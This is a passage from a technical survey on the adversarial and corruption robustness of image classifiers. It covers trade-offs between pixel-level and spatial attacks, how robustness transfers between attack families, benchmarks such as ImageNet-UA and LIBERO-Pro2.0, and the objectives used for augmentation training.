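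By the theorem, every classifier's average error across the two attacks is at least $1/2 - O(1/\sqrt{N})$. This bound approaches the error rate of random guessing as the range of movement grows. For 49 positions, $\alpha = 2$ and at least 200 weak features, Tramèr and Boneh estimated numerically that the minimum average error is about 42.5%. A classifier chosen for just one of the attacks can keep its error against that attack below 10%.

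### Training against one attack or both

Tramèr and Boneh also trained networks on real images, with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 4/255 for CIFAR-10. The spatial attack combined rotations of up to 30 degrees with shifts of up to 3 pixels. For joint training, they applied each attack separately to every training image and trained on the version with the higher loss. The table gives the average accuracy under the two attacks and the share of 1,000 test images that the network classified correctly under both attacks, applied separately.

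| Training | MNIST, average | MNIST, both | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-10, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ attacks | 45.8% | 0.2% | 40.0% | 8.7% |
| Rotations and shifts | 47.3% | 0.0% | 41.3% | 0.0% |
| Joint | 87.6% | 83.8% | 72.4% | 65.7% |

Training against one attack gave almost no protection against the other. Joint training worked far better, but not as well as it could have if the two kinds of robustness didn't conflict. On CIFAR-10, the network trained only against ℓ∞ attacks withstood 71.0% of them, and the network trained only against spatial attacks withstood about 83% of those. A single network that matched both could have scored up to 71.0% in the last column. Joint training fell about 5 points short of that limit on CIFAR-10 and about 8 points short of the corresponding limit on MNIST. The conflict was much milder than in the data model,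 where the average couldn't exceed 57.5%.

On MNIST, networks trained against only ℓ∞, ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks withstood 91.1%, 78.5% and 71.8% of those attacks respectively, but a network trained jointly against all three types withstood all three on only 52.4% of images. Part of the reason is that ℓ∞ training taught the first layer to ignore any pixel with a value below about 0.3. This shortcut works against ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 0.3 because most of an MNIST image is black background, and these attacks can't raise a black pixel above that threshold.

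An ℓ2 attack can raise a few pixels well past the threshold, but the loss is almost flat below it, so the gradients give PGD little indication of which pixels to change. The ℓ∞ specialist appeared to withstand 78.1% of ℓ2 attacks when the search used gradients, but withstood 14.0% when the search used only the network's outputs. The joint network learned the same shortcut, so the attacks used to train it missed many of the perturbations it needed to learn from.

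Robustness to several ℓp attacks at once is still low in recent results. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several specialised sub-networks and chooses between them for each input. On CIFAR-100, it withstood all three of the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks on 18.23% of images, compared with 15.86% for the better of two earlier methods.

### Attacks that mix families

A network that is robust to rotations and perturbations separately may still fail on an image that is both rotated and perturbed, since neither family can produce that image alone. Similarly, a network that is robust to horizontal and vertical flips separately may fail on a half-turn, which combines the two.

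Tramèr and Boneh defined an attack that divides its budget between types of perturbation. For example, it might rotate the image by up to 15 degrees instead of 30, shift it by up to 1.5 pixels instead of 3, and then apply an ℓ∞ perturbation with half the usual budget. The attacker can choose a different division for each image.

For linear classifiers, mixing two ℓp attacks in this way is no more effective than using the stronger attack alone (their Claim 3). If an ℓ∞ attack can lower the score by 3 and an ℓ1 attack by 2, an even mixture lowers it by 1.5 + 1 = 2.5, less than the ℓ∞ attack alone.

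Movement is different because its effect doesn't shrink in proportion to its range. Theorem 4 shows that in their data model, mixing ℓ∞ perturbations with rotations and shifts makes a strictly stronger attack on a linear classifier that gives every feature a positive weight and the strong feature the largest. The proof constructs an input like this one:

- The correct label has a score of 110, and the answer changes if the score falls below zero.
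- A full ℓ∞ attack lowers the score by 100, which leaves 10.
- The most damaging movement also lowers it by 100, which leaves 10.
- That movement only swaps the strong feature with a neighbour, so it uses 2 of the 49 positions, or about 4% of the movement budget.
- The attacker can spend the other 96% on pixel changes. The total reduction is 196, and the score falls to −86.

Mixing ℓp attacks can also be stronger than choosing one of them when the classifier is nonlinear. In one version of the data model, a classifier that uses only the sign of the strong feature and adds the weak ones has at most 35% error when the attacker must choose between ℓ∞ and ℓ1. But an attacker who mixes them can set the strong feature to zero and remove every weak feature's correlation with the label. The input then carries no information about the label, so no classifier can get its error below 50%.

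On the jointly trained networks, the mixed attacks had these effects:

| Data and attacks | Accuracy against either attack | Accuracy against mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ with rotations and shifts | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ with rotations and shifts | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ with ℓ1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |

The pattern fits the theory for linear classifiers. Mixing in rotations and shifts lowered accuracy by 10 to 21 points, while mixing ℓ∞ with ℓ1 lowered it by 3. The search used randomly chosen rotations and shifts, so the true worst-case accuracy may be lower.

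Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, objected that dividing the budget makes the attacker unreasonably weak. People can hardly tell a rotated image from the same rotated image with a small perturbation, so there is little reason to shrink the perturbation as the rotation grows. The researchers let the attacker use the full range of both. In nearly the same data model, they proved that no linear classifier can exceed 50% accuracy under this attack if the strong feature can move to an eighth of the positions, although one can exceed 99% without an attack.

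Their CIFAR-10 experiments show that testing attacks separately can miss a weakness to their combination. A network trained on whichever was worse for each image, an ℓ∞ attack or a rotation with a shift, classified 49.9% of test images correctly against either attack but 14.3% against the full combination. Training that alternated between the two attacks and combinations of them raised accuracy against the full combination to 35.3%, while accuracy against either attack barely changed, at 49.2%. Much of the weakness against combinations therefore came from leaving them out of training.

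*Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) tests robot-control models on matched tasks under six kinds of perturbation, first one at a time and then all at once.

### Random rotations and adversarial perturbations

Kamath and colleagues studied random rotations and shifts instead of worst-case ones. Their data model keeps the strong feature, which matches the label with probability $p$, and puts it at the centre of the image, where rotation doesn't move it. The weak features now follow a fixed pattern, some positively correlated with the label and others negatively, so rotating the image moves the pattern. With $p$ close to one half, the best classifier for unrotated inputs is at least 97% accurate on them but at most 85% accurate on rotated ones.

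Their main theorem relates accuracy on randomly rotated inputs to accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack:

$$\text{adversarial accuracy} \le 1 - \frac{1-p}{p}\times\text{accuracy on rotated inputs}.$$

If $p$ is 0.6, a classifier with 97% accuracy on rotated inputs can have at most 35% accuracy under attack. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness cannot both be high, but this depends on $p$. If $p$ is 0.95, the limit is 95%, and a classifier that uses only the centre feature reaches 95% on both measures. The same inequality also holds for unrotated inputs, so the theorem describes a general tradeoff between accuracy and adversarial robustness in this data model, more than one specific to rotations.

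They also trained networks on real images. The table gives their results for one convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with random rotations of up to 180 degrees and ℓ∞ attacks of up to 8/255.

| Training | Unaltered images | Random rotations | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 34.0% | 0.1% |
| Rotations | 85.0% | 83.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 80.1% | 33.1% | 44.9% |
| Adversarial, then rotations | 85.5% | 84.0% | 0.0% |
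| Rotations, then adversarial | 81.0% | 33.2% | 45.8% |
| Both at once | 54.6% | 53.7% | 32.8% |
| Rotations, then both with gradually rising difficulty | 66.6% | 63.0% | 37.2% |

Training on one family and then the other failed because the network lost the robustness it had learned first. Training on rotations and adversarial perturbations together gave some robustness to each but greatly reduced accuracy on ordinary images. The last row shows CuSP, which widens the rotations and raises the perturbation budget in stages. It beat training on both at once in every column, so part of the apparent conflict between the two kinds of robustness came from the training procedure.

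The table is weaker evidence that one kind of robustness directly damages the other. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on rotated images by only 1 point, and the ordinary network had no adversarial robustness to lose. The evidence for a gradual trade-off comes from Kamath and colleagues' other experiments. Fewer of the network's answers survived even small attacks of up to 2/255 as the range of training rotations grew, and fewer survived rotation as the perturbation budget in adversarial training grew. In their *Supplementary Material*, they note a gap between this gradual trade-off and what their theorem proves.

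*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge et al., 2021) gives a simpler example. One class is a single white dot on a grey background, and the other is a single black dot in the same place. A linear classifier can use only that pixel, and an attacker then has to change the image by an ℓ2 distance of 1 to fool it. A linear classifier that must give the same answer wherever the dot appears can do no better than weight all pixels equally, so it responds only to total brightness. In a 28 × 28 image, the attacker can cancel the white dot by darkening every pixel by 1/784, an ℓ2 change of only 1/28, or about 0.036.

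Real networks behaved similarly. A change of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ was enough to alter the prediction of a fully shift-invariant convolutional network on an image with $d$ pixels, while a network without shift invariance required a change of about 1. On MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing, the networks without shift invariance were also more robust to adversarial attacks.

However, a shift-invariant classifier doesn't have to be this fragile. A nonlinear classifier could compare how far the brightest pixel is above grey with how far the darkest is below it. Its output wouldn't depend on the dot's position, and fooling it would take an ℓ2 change of about 0.71 at any image size. The networks in the experiment didn't learn such a rule.

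### Do natural images force a conflict?

The main objection to all these theorems is that their data models are very simple. In Tramèr and Boneh's model, every feature is vulnerable to one attack or the other by design. If we add 99 more strong features, each independently right 95% of the time, and the classifier takes a majority vote among all 100, the conflict between the two kinds of robustness disappears, because an ℓ∞ change of 0.06 can't flip any of these features and an ℓ1 budget of 2 can flip only one. The theorems don't show whether photographs contain features like these, but people recognise cats in both slightly rotated and slightly noisy photographs, which suggests that photographs do.

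Tramèr and Boneh accept that their distribution is much simpler than real data and that their theorems do not prove that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They hypothesize that current networks learn superficial image statistics that share some properties with the simple distribution. If so, the theorems explain how a trade-off can arise from the features networks use, even if better features exist.

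Tramèr and Boneh proved that ℓp attacks and rotations with shifts are nearly mutually exclusive for their data model, but did not prove it for photographs. Later papers sometimes omit this qualification. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes mutually exclusive perturbations as a fundamental limitation and gives this pair as a classic example.

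Two details of Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 experiments suggest that the trade-off they measured isn't inherent in the images. First, the jointly trained networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images, so they could meet both requirements there. They did worse on new images, perhaps because they had memorised the training images instead of finding features that resist both attacks. Second, rotating or shifting an image left black pixels at the border. A program could check for these and pass the image to the network trained for that type of attack, which would give an average accuracy of about 77%, higher than either joint training method achieved. Tramèr and Boneh point out this solution but leave open why the networks didn't learn it.

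*Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement* (2020) provides some support for their hypothesis about features. It trained classifiers on a version of the data meant to keep only features that resist ℓp attacks. These classifiers coped with rotations and shifts worse than classifiers trained on the original images, even when their architecture was designed to handle them.

*TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) argues, without assuming a particular data distribution, that robustness to ℓp perturbations can conflict with robustness to colour changes. To resist small ℓp perturbations, a classifier needs a small gradient, meaning that its loss changes slowly in every direction. To ignore colour, it needs a gradient of zero in the directions that change colour. If the direction that best separates the classes partly overlaps with a colour direction, ignoring colour discards some useful signal,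 and the classifier has to respond more strongly to the rest.

In two dimensions, suppose the useful direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the horizontal axis is colour. A gradient of length 1 along the useful direction gives a response of 1 in that direction. If the output must not change with colour, the gradient must be vertical, and it needs a length of 1/0.8 = 1.25 to give the same response. A small ℓ2 perturbation can then change the output by 25% more. This argument covers only small changes and requires the useful direction to overlap partly with the colour axis. The increase is small if the overlap is small.

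The conflict also depends on which spatial changes the test includes. In *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, Sun, Li and Lin (2021) trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of larger photographs, using adversarial training of increasing strength. As the strength increased, robustness to rotations and shifts tended to fall, but robustness to elastic deformations rose steadily on all three datasets.

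## How robustness transfers between families in experiments

Researchers usually use a transfer table to measure how much robustness carries over between families. They train one network against each family and test every network on every family. The table has a row for each training family and a column for each test family. The diagonal shows how well each network handles the family it trained on, and the other cells show how well it handles the rest. The table also needs a row for an ordinary network, because a score of 40% is a gain if the ordinary network scores 5% on the same test family and a loss if it scores 60%.

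### Matching the budgets

An ℓ∞ budget is measured in brightness steps, while an elastic deformation's budget is measured in pixels of displacement, and no formula converts one into the other. A network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations may do well under deformations of one pixel and badly under deformations of eight pixels. An evaluator who tests only one deformation size can therefore make transfer look good or bad depending on the size chosen.

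Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, tested a range of budgets for each family. They chose the smallest budget so that a network trained against the attack would be about as accurate as an ordinary network is on unaltered images. They chose the largest so that the attack would either greatly reduce the accuracy of networks trained against it or change the images enough to confuse people. To show why the choice of range matters, they also made a table with deliberately mismatched ranges, in which the ℓ1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than in the full results.

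Even with matched ranges, doubling an ℓ∞ budget may not add as much difficulty as doubling an elastic one. Kang and colleagues therefore drew only conclusions that do not depend on how difficulty grows within each range.

### Five types of attack on ImageNet photographs

The experiments used a ResNet-50 network and 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with images of 224 by 224 pixels. Each type of attack had six or seven budgets, each double the one before, for a total of 32 attacks.

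| Attack | What it changes | Range of budgets |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Colour values | 1 to 32 brightness steps |
| ℓ2 | Colour values | 150 to 4,800 (0.4 to 12 steps if spread evenly) |
| ℓ1 | Colour values | 9,562.5 to 612,000 (0.06 to 4 steps if spread evenly) |
| JPEG | The numbers that encode the picture in JPEG compression | 0.03 to 1 |
| Elastic | The positions of pixels, with smoothed displacements | 0.25 to 16 pixels before smoothing |

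Each attack targeted one wrong class, chosen at random from the other 99. Causing a specific error is harder than causing any error, so the accuracies are higher than they would be under the untargeted attacks used in most other tests.

Training against elastic deformations with budgets of 4 pixels or more generally improved accuracy against deformations of that size, but lowered it against every other type of attack. Results for a single, small elastic budget would not have shown this. Kang and colleagues were not confident that their search found the worst deformations, even with 100 steps. A weak search would make the networks look more robust to elastic attacks than they were, but it would not explain why they became less robust to the others.

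Training against ℓ2 attacks transferred better than training against ℓ∞ attacks. The ℓ2-trained networks were slightly less accurate against ℓ∞ attacks and more accurate against all the other types. This held across the whole range of budgets for which ℓ∞ training was useful.

### ImageNet-UA: attacks kept out of training

A follow-up paper, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that scores networks on six attacks that developers agree not to train against. The six are the ℓ1, JPEG and elastic attacks and three new ones, which add simulated fog, simulated snow or striped patterns called Gabor noise. A search algorithm adjusts details such as the direction and brightness of the snowflakes until the network makes a mistake. The search often produced lighter snow than a random simulation does, and the lighter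 snow caused more errors.

To put attacks of different strengths on one scale, the benchmark compares a network with specialists, meaning networks trained against the attack in question. For an attack $A$ with six budgets $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_6$, the score is

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{network's accuracy at } \varepsilon_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{best specialist's accuracy at } \varepsilon_k}.$$

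Suppose the best specialists score 85%, 80%, 70%, 55%, 40% and 30%, which add up to 360, and the network under test scores 70%, 50%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%, which add up to 180. Its UAR is then 50.

The table shows some results for ResNet-50 on the same 100 classes. The last column gives the average UAR over the six attacks kept out of training.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | UAR, ℓ∞ | UAR, ℓ2 | Average UAR, six other attacks |
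|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, up to 4 steps | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, up to 16 steps | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, up to 32 steps | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, up to 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| ℓ2, up to 4,800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |
| ℓ∞ (16) and ℓ2 (4,800) together | 68.4% | 81.5 | 87.9 | 50.9 |

ℓ∞ training with a budget of 4 steps tripled the average score on attacks not used in training. Raising the budget to 16 steps improved the ℓ∞ score by 17 points but lowered the average on the other attacks by about 5, so a developer who looked only at ℓ∞ scores would have picked the network with less general robustness.

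The stronger ℓ∞ training also lowered accuracy on unaltered images, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the network trained with an ℓ2 budget of 4,800 was even less accurate on them and still averaged 50.5 on the six other attacks.

Compared with ordinary training, ℓ2 training substantially improved the scores on all six attacks except fog. Training against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks together took twice the computation and barely improved the scores further. Models trained against a single attack scored above 80 on that attack, and often above 90, far higher than the average of about 51.

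Kang and colleagues also tested networks without adversarial training. AugMix, which trains on blends of randomly altered copies of each image, raised ResNet-50's average score against the six attacks from 13.2 to 23.2. The score against the elastic attack rose from 24.9 to 38.8, while the score against the JPEG attack stayed at 1.8. Training on random changes can therefore help against some changes that an attacker chooses.

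### From one kind of noise to another

Transfer can also fail when nobody searches for the worst case. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained ResNet-50-like networks on pictures from 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. They trained each network on one kind of distortion, such as blur, low contrast or rotation by right angles. On that distortion, the network recognised more images than people did, although the people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second.

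Two of the distortions were salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white, and uniform noise, which adds a random amount, within fixed limits, to every pixel. They look very similar to people, but a network trained on either one scored close to chance on the other. Training on a single distortion slightly improved accuracy on a few of the others and reduced it on some.

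Training on a wider mix of distortions didn't make networks robust to unseen noise. Geirhos and colleagues trained two networks on eight distortions each, leaving out one of the two kinds of noise. Both networks did well on all eight, but scored only 11% to 14% on the noise left out of their training. Guessing would give 6.25%, and a network trained on that noise scored over 70%.

### Similar changes transfer better

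Networks cope with some changes that were missing from their training. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that these changes can often be predicted by their similarity to the changes used in training. For example, training on geometric changes reduced errors on motion blur, though no training images contained it. The geometric changes included laying several shifted copies of a picture over each other, which resembles blur. Training on colour changes did not reduce errors on motion blur.

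They measured similarity in four steps:

1. Take an ordinary trained network and record its last internal features for an image before and after a transformation.
2. Average the difference over 100 images. This gives a vector $f(t)$ that describes the transformation $t$.
3. Average these vectors over 100 random versions of the corruption $c$ used in the test, such as motion blur.
4. Find the distance from that average to the nearest of 100,000 transformations drawn from the training scheme.

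In symbols, with $\mathcal{A}$ for the sampled training transformations, the distance is

$$d = \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \big\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \big\|.$$

The formula uses the nearest training transformation because a few similar examples can be enough to make a model robust. In one experiment, some training images had motion blur and others had impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values. Errors on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images had it.

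Mintun and colleagues compared 512 training schemes on 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10. For 12 of them, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, where 1 would mean that the schemes rank in the same order on both. Distance predicted error poorly for changes of brightness. Similarity may also help explain why robustness failed to transfer between the two kinds of noise, if a network's features separate two patterns that people find alike, but this experiment didn't test that.

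If similarity drives transfer, a training method can do well on a benchmark mainly because the changes it makes to training images resemble those in the test. ImageNet-C, a widely used benchmark, applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet photographs. Mintun and colleagues created 30 more and kept the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C. They set the strengths of the new corruptions so that an ordinary network made about as many errors on them as on ImageNet-C.

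| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the new corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, and AugMix were practically tied on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions, Patch Gaussian's advantage over ordinary training shrank from 8.8 points to 1.1, while AugMix's shrank from 8.9 to 5.3. Schemes that change the training images in a wide variety of ways tended to transfer better, perhaps because they are more likely to include something similar to a new corruption.

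Here too, results for individual corruptions differ widely from the average. The strongest method in the table cut the error by 31 points on a new corruption with a regular wave pattern, but by only about 2 points on another called "inverse sparkles". Similarity to the corruptions in ImageNet-C also doesn't fully explain the results. Training on images repainted in the style of other pictures lost 3.4 points on the new set, although such images don't look like those corruptions.

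### Pixel perturbations and local deformations

Sun and colleagues found that stronger adversarial training, measured by the number of PGD steps, helped against local deformations but tended to hurt against rotations and shifts. For each network, they counted only the images it classified correctly before the attack, so the results don't simply reflect differences in ordinary accuracy.

The deformation attack limits how far each pixel can move but doesn't require neighbouring pixels to move together. It tended to rearrange pixels within small areas, especially where colours change sharply. The altered images may therefore look more like pixel noise than a bent picture, which would make the transfer less surprising. But ℓ2 training also helped against smoothed deformations in ImageNet-UA, so the gain isn't limited to local rearrangements of pixels.

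The evidence for a trade-off with rotations is weaker. The attack adjusts six numbers that rotate, shift, stretch and skew the image, and it finds them by following gradients. In Engstrom and colleagues' tests, this method missed most of the harmful rotations. Their more thorough grid search showed that ℓ∞ training reduced robustness on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10.

Sun and colleagues explain the difference by which pixels the networks depend on. They made heatmaps of the pixels that most affect each network's output. Networks trained against pixel perturbations depended on relatively few pixels, mainly along the outlines of objects, whereas networks trained against rotations and shifts depended on many pixels spread over the picture. These results fit the pattern of transfer but don't prove that the difference in pixels explains it.

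### Helpful and harmful pairs

Robustness that transfers from one family to another may not transfer back. In their work on training against many attacks, Wang and colleagues started with a CIFAR-10 network that was already robust to ℓ∞ attacks. They trained it against one attack after another, with three passes through the data for each. After each stage, they measured the change in accuracy against all the attacks.

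Training against Gabor noise or ℓ1 attacks improved robustness to several other types of attack. Training against JPEG attacks reduced robustness to other types the most, and training against an attack that adds wood-grain patterns also reduced it widely. ℓ∞ training improved robustness to ℓ2 attacks, but ℓ2 training reduced robustness to ℓ∞ attacks. Training against snow reduced robustness to elastic deformations much more than training against elastic deformations reduced robustness to snow.

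The order of training and the starting point affect these results. A network already trained against ℓ∞ attacks has a lot of ℓ∞ robustness to lose. In ImageNet-UA, where training started without that robustness, ℓ2 training raised the ℓ∞ score from 7.3 to almost 80. Three passes are also very few, and training against some attacks reduced the network's robustness to those same attacks. The results are therefore better evidence of what happens when developers adapt a robust network in stages than of whether two kinds of robustness are compatible.

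Mixing the attacks worked much better than taking them in stages. Wang and colleagues chose the attack at each training step with a bandit algorithm, which favoured attacks that had recently improved overall robustness but still tried the others from time to time. After ten passes with 21 attacks, average accuracy under attack had risen from 33.5% to 51.8%, and accuracy on unaltered images from 82.9% to 85.3%. A simpler method that favoured the attacks the network handled worst reached 51.5% under attack, so most of that gain came from mixing the attacks.

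### From synthetic changes to natural ones

All these tests alter images by a rule, and researchers have disagreed about whether the results predict accuracy on pictures people collect under new conditions. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to synthetic changes often brought little or no robustness to natural ones, with training on larger and more varied datasets the main exception. They measured robustness as accuracy beyond what a model's score on ordinary test images predicted, so general gains in accuracy did not count.

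In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) collected new test sets with natural changes in style, blur, location and camera use. They found that larger models and artificial augmentation could improve accuracy on these sets.

Mintun and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The two studies used different synthetic changes and different natural ones, and robustness may carry over only when the synthetic change resembles the natural one. Training on artificial blur could then help with photographs from a shaky camera but not with paintings. Mintun and colleagues did not test this explanation on natural images.

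Pretraining on a very large dataset seems to help more evenly with random corruptions than with attacks. One network pretrained on about a billion images had nearly the same error on ImageNet-C (38.1%) as on the dissimilar corruptions (39.2%). In ImageNet-UA, pretraining the same kind of network at that scale raised its average UAR on the six attacks from 13.4 to 19.0, but raised its ℓ∞ score only from 2.5 to 3.0.

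Large pretrained models that control robots can still be much more robust to some kinds of change than to others. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests policies, the programs that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a simulated robot arm. The benchmark makes 42 kinds of change to tasks such as putting a packet of cream cheese in a basket. One policy, FastWAM, succeeded in 97.8% of trials without changes and 87.5% with changes to the robot's starting position or calibration, but only 5.2% with changes to the camera or image quality. Another, LingBot-VA, succeeded in 6.3% of trials when the camera was in a new position from the start and 60.8% when it moved during the task.

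### Combining changes

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also combines changes that policies handle fairly well one at a time. The table gives success rates. The first change alters the shapes of the object and its container and how they must fit together, the second changes an object's colour, and the third delays commands to the arm and the gripper by different amounts.

| Policy | New fit | New colour | Arm and gripper out of step | New fit and colour | New fit and out of step |
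|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 69.6% | 94.2% | 69.6% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| π0.5 | 70.0% | 92.5% | 83.8% | 12.5% | 12.1% |
| Anchor-Align | 72.5% | 86.7% | 79.6% | 10.0% | 11.3% |
| FastWAM | 80.3% | 91.2% | 83.7% | 9.2% | 11.7% |
| Cosmos Policy | 87.5% | 99.2% | 81.7% | 12.9% | 11.7% |

A third combination, which added a new table texture to the new fit and the mistimed commands, left success at 10.0% to 12.9%.

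These drops are too large to be explained by separate failures adding up, which *LIBERO-Pro2.0* cautions can by itself make a combination harder than each of its parts. OpenVLA-OFT failed 30.4% of trials with the new fit and 5.8% with the new colour. Even if these failures never coincided, it should have succeeded in 63.8% of trials with both, but it succeeded in only 12.5%.

The combined tasks, rather than the policies, may be the cause. All 15 success rates for these three combinations are close to or slightly below 12.5%, or one of the test's eight tasks. Five different policies are unlikely to fail so uniformly unless the combinations made most of the tasks nearly impossible. All three combinations include the new fit, while success stayed at 73% to 87% in three others without it.

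An object blocking the destination reduced success to between 15% and 21%, but success was 60% to 81% when the robot's joints were also suddenly displaced. This result is even harder to explain by the policies' abilities, because an extra disturbance should not make a task so much easier. The software may not have applied both changes in full. Reviewers went through six rounds of watching recordings of the 1,648 tasks with single changes, and the same check on the combined tasks could show whether the policies or the tasks caused the result.

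## Training on transformed images

In Engstrom and colleagues' ImageNet tests, training on random rotations and shifts raised grid accuracy by less than 2 points, while training on the worst of ten such transformations raised it by 21 points. Both methods used the same family of transformations and differed mainly in the objective, the quantity that training minimizes.

### Three objectives

Let $f(x)$ be the list of probabilities that a network gives to the classes. The loss $\ell$ is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct label, so it is zero for a perfect answer and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. For $n$ training images, the three main objectives are

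$$\text{average loss:}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{t\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(T_t x_i),y_i)\big],$$

$$\text{worst of } k\text{:}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j\le k}\,\ell(f(T_{t_j}x_i),y_i),$$

$$\text{loss plus penalty:}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell(f(x_i),y_i)+\lambda\,D\big(f(x_i),f(T_t x_i)\big)\Big].$$

In the third, $D$ measures how much the outputs for two versions of an image differ, and $\lambda$ sets how much that difference counts. Suppose a cat-and-dog network gives these (invented) outputs for one photograph of a cat, with $D$ as the squared distance between the two lists of probabilities:

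| Rotation | Probability of "cat" | Loss | Squared distance from the upright output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 10° | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 20° | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| 30° | 0.10 | 2.30 | 1.28 |

The average loss over the four copies is 0.79. The worst-of-four loss is 2.30, which is the loss on the 30-degree copy. Raising the 10-degree copy's probability to 0.90 would lower the average by 0.03 and leave the worst case unchanged. With $\lambda = 1$ and the 30-degree copy as the second version, the third objective is 0.11 + 1.28 = 1.39.

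The penalty doesn't use the label. If the network gave "cat" a probability of 0.10 at all four angles, the penalty would be zero, and only the ordinary loss would push the network towards the right answer.

The $k$ transformations are drawn at random, so if 5% of the family is harmful to an image, ten draws include a harmful one about 40% of the time. With $k = 1$ there is only one transformation to choose from, so the method becomes ordinary augmentation.

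### Augmentation as averaging over an orbit

Augmented training changes each image at random every time it uses the image. Chen and colleagues show that each training step is, on average, the step that would reduce the loss averaged over the image's whole orbit. Training therefore behaves as if the network saw the full orbit at once, with some added noise.

If the group leaves the distribution of images exactly unchanged, this averaging makes the training loss a more precise estimate of the true loss. Write $L(x)$ for a fixed network's loss on an image and $\bar L(x)$ for its average over the orbit. The two have the same mean over the distribution, and

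$$\mathrm{Var}\,L(X)=\mathrm{Var}\,\bar L(X)+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_g\,L(gX)\big].$$

The last term is the variance within orbits. It vanishes when training averages over the orbit, as *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) also explains.

Suppose the only transformation is a mirror flip, and the data consist of two equally common mirror pairs. The network's losses are 0.2 and 1.0 on the first pair, and 0.6 and 1.4 on the second. The variance over all four images is 0.20. Augmentation replaces each image's loss with its pair's average, 0.6 or 1.0, which reduces the variance to 0.04. The estimate of the average loss is then as precise as one from five times as many images without augmentation. Precision matters because training selects a network by its training loss, and a noisy loss makes it easier to select one that does well on those images by chance.

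Chen and colleagues simulated lists of 100 random numbers whose distribution stayed the same when the order was reversed. Averaging over both orders halved the mean squared error of their estimates. They also trained a network on CIFAR-10 with flips and crops, which helped most when they used only half the training images.

### When the symmetry is only approximate

Suppose 90% of the images in the mirror-pair example face left, the direction with the lower loss in each pair. The network's true average loss is then 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.48, but the augmented loss is still 0.80 because augmentation counts both directions equally, which gives a bias of 0.32. Chen and colleagues prove that this bias is at most the average Wasserstein distance between the losses on original and transformed images. The bias is small if the transformation barely changes the distribution.

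More training images reduce the variance but not the bias, so an augmentation that helps with a small dataset can hurt with a large one. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues measured this in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (2022) using an exchange rate, the number of extra real images that a network trained without augmentation would need to match one trained with it. They used CINIC-10, a larger dataset similar to CIFAR-10. TrivialAug applies one of 14 colour and geometric changes to each image, along with flips and crops. With 50,000 real images, it was worth about 100,000 more, but its value fell quickly as the dataset grew. Horizontal flips were worth less with smaller datasets, but by extrapolation they would still help with 350,000 images.

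The bias matters only if the goal is accuracy on ordinary images. A developer who wants a network to do well on randomly rotated images should minimise the average loss over those rotations, however rare they are in the original data. Augmentation with the same family and $Q$ as the test is then ordinary training on the transformed distribution, except that all the copies come from the same $n$ originals.

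The theory also requires a group, so it covers flips and full turns but not rotations limited to 30 degrees.

### Adding a penalty to the search

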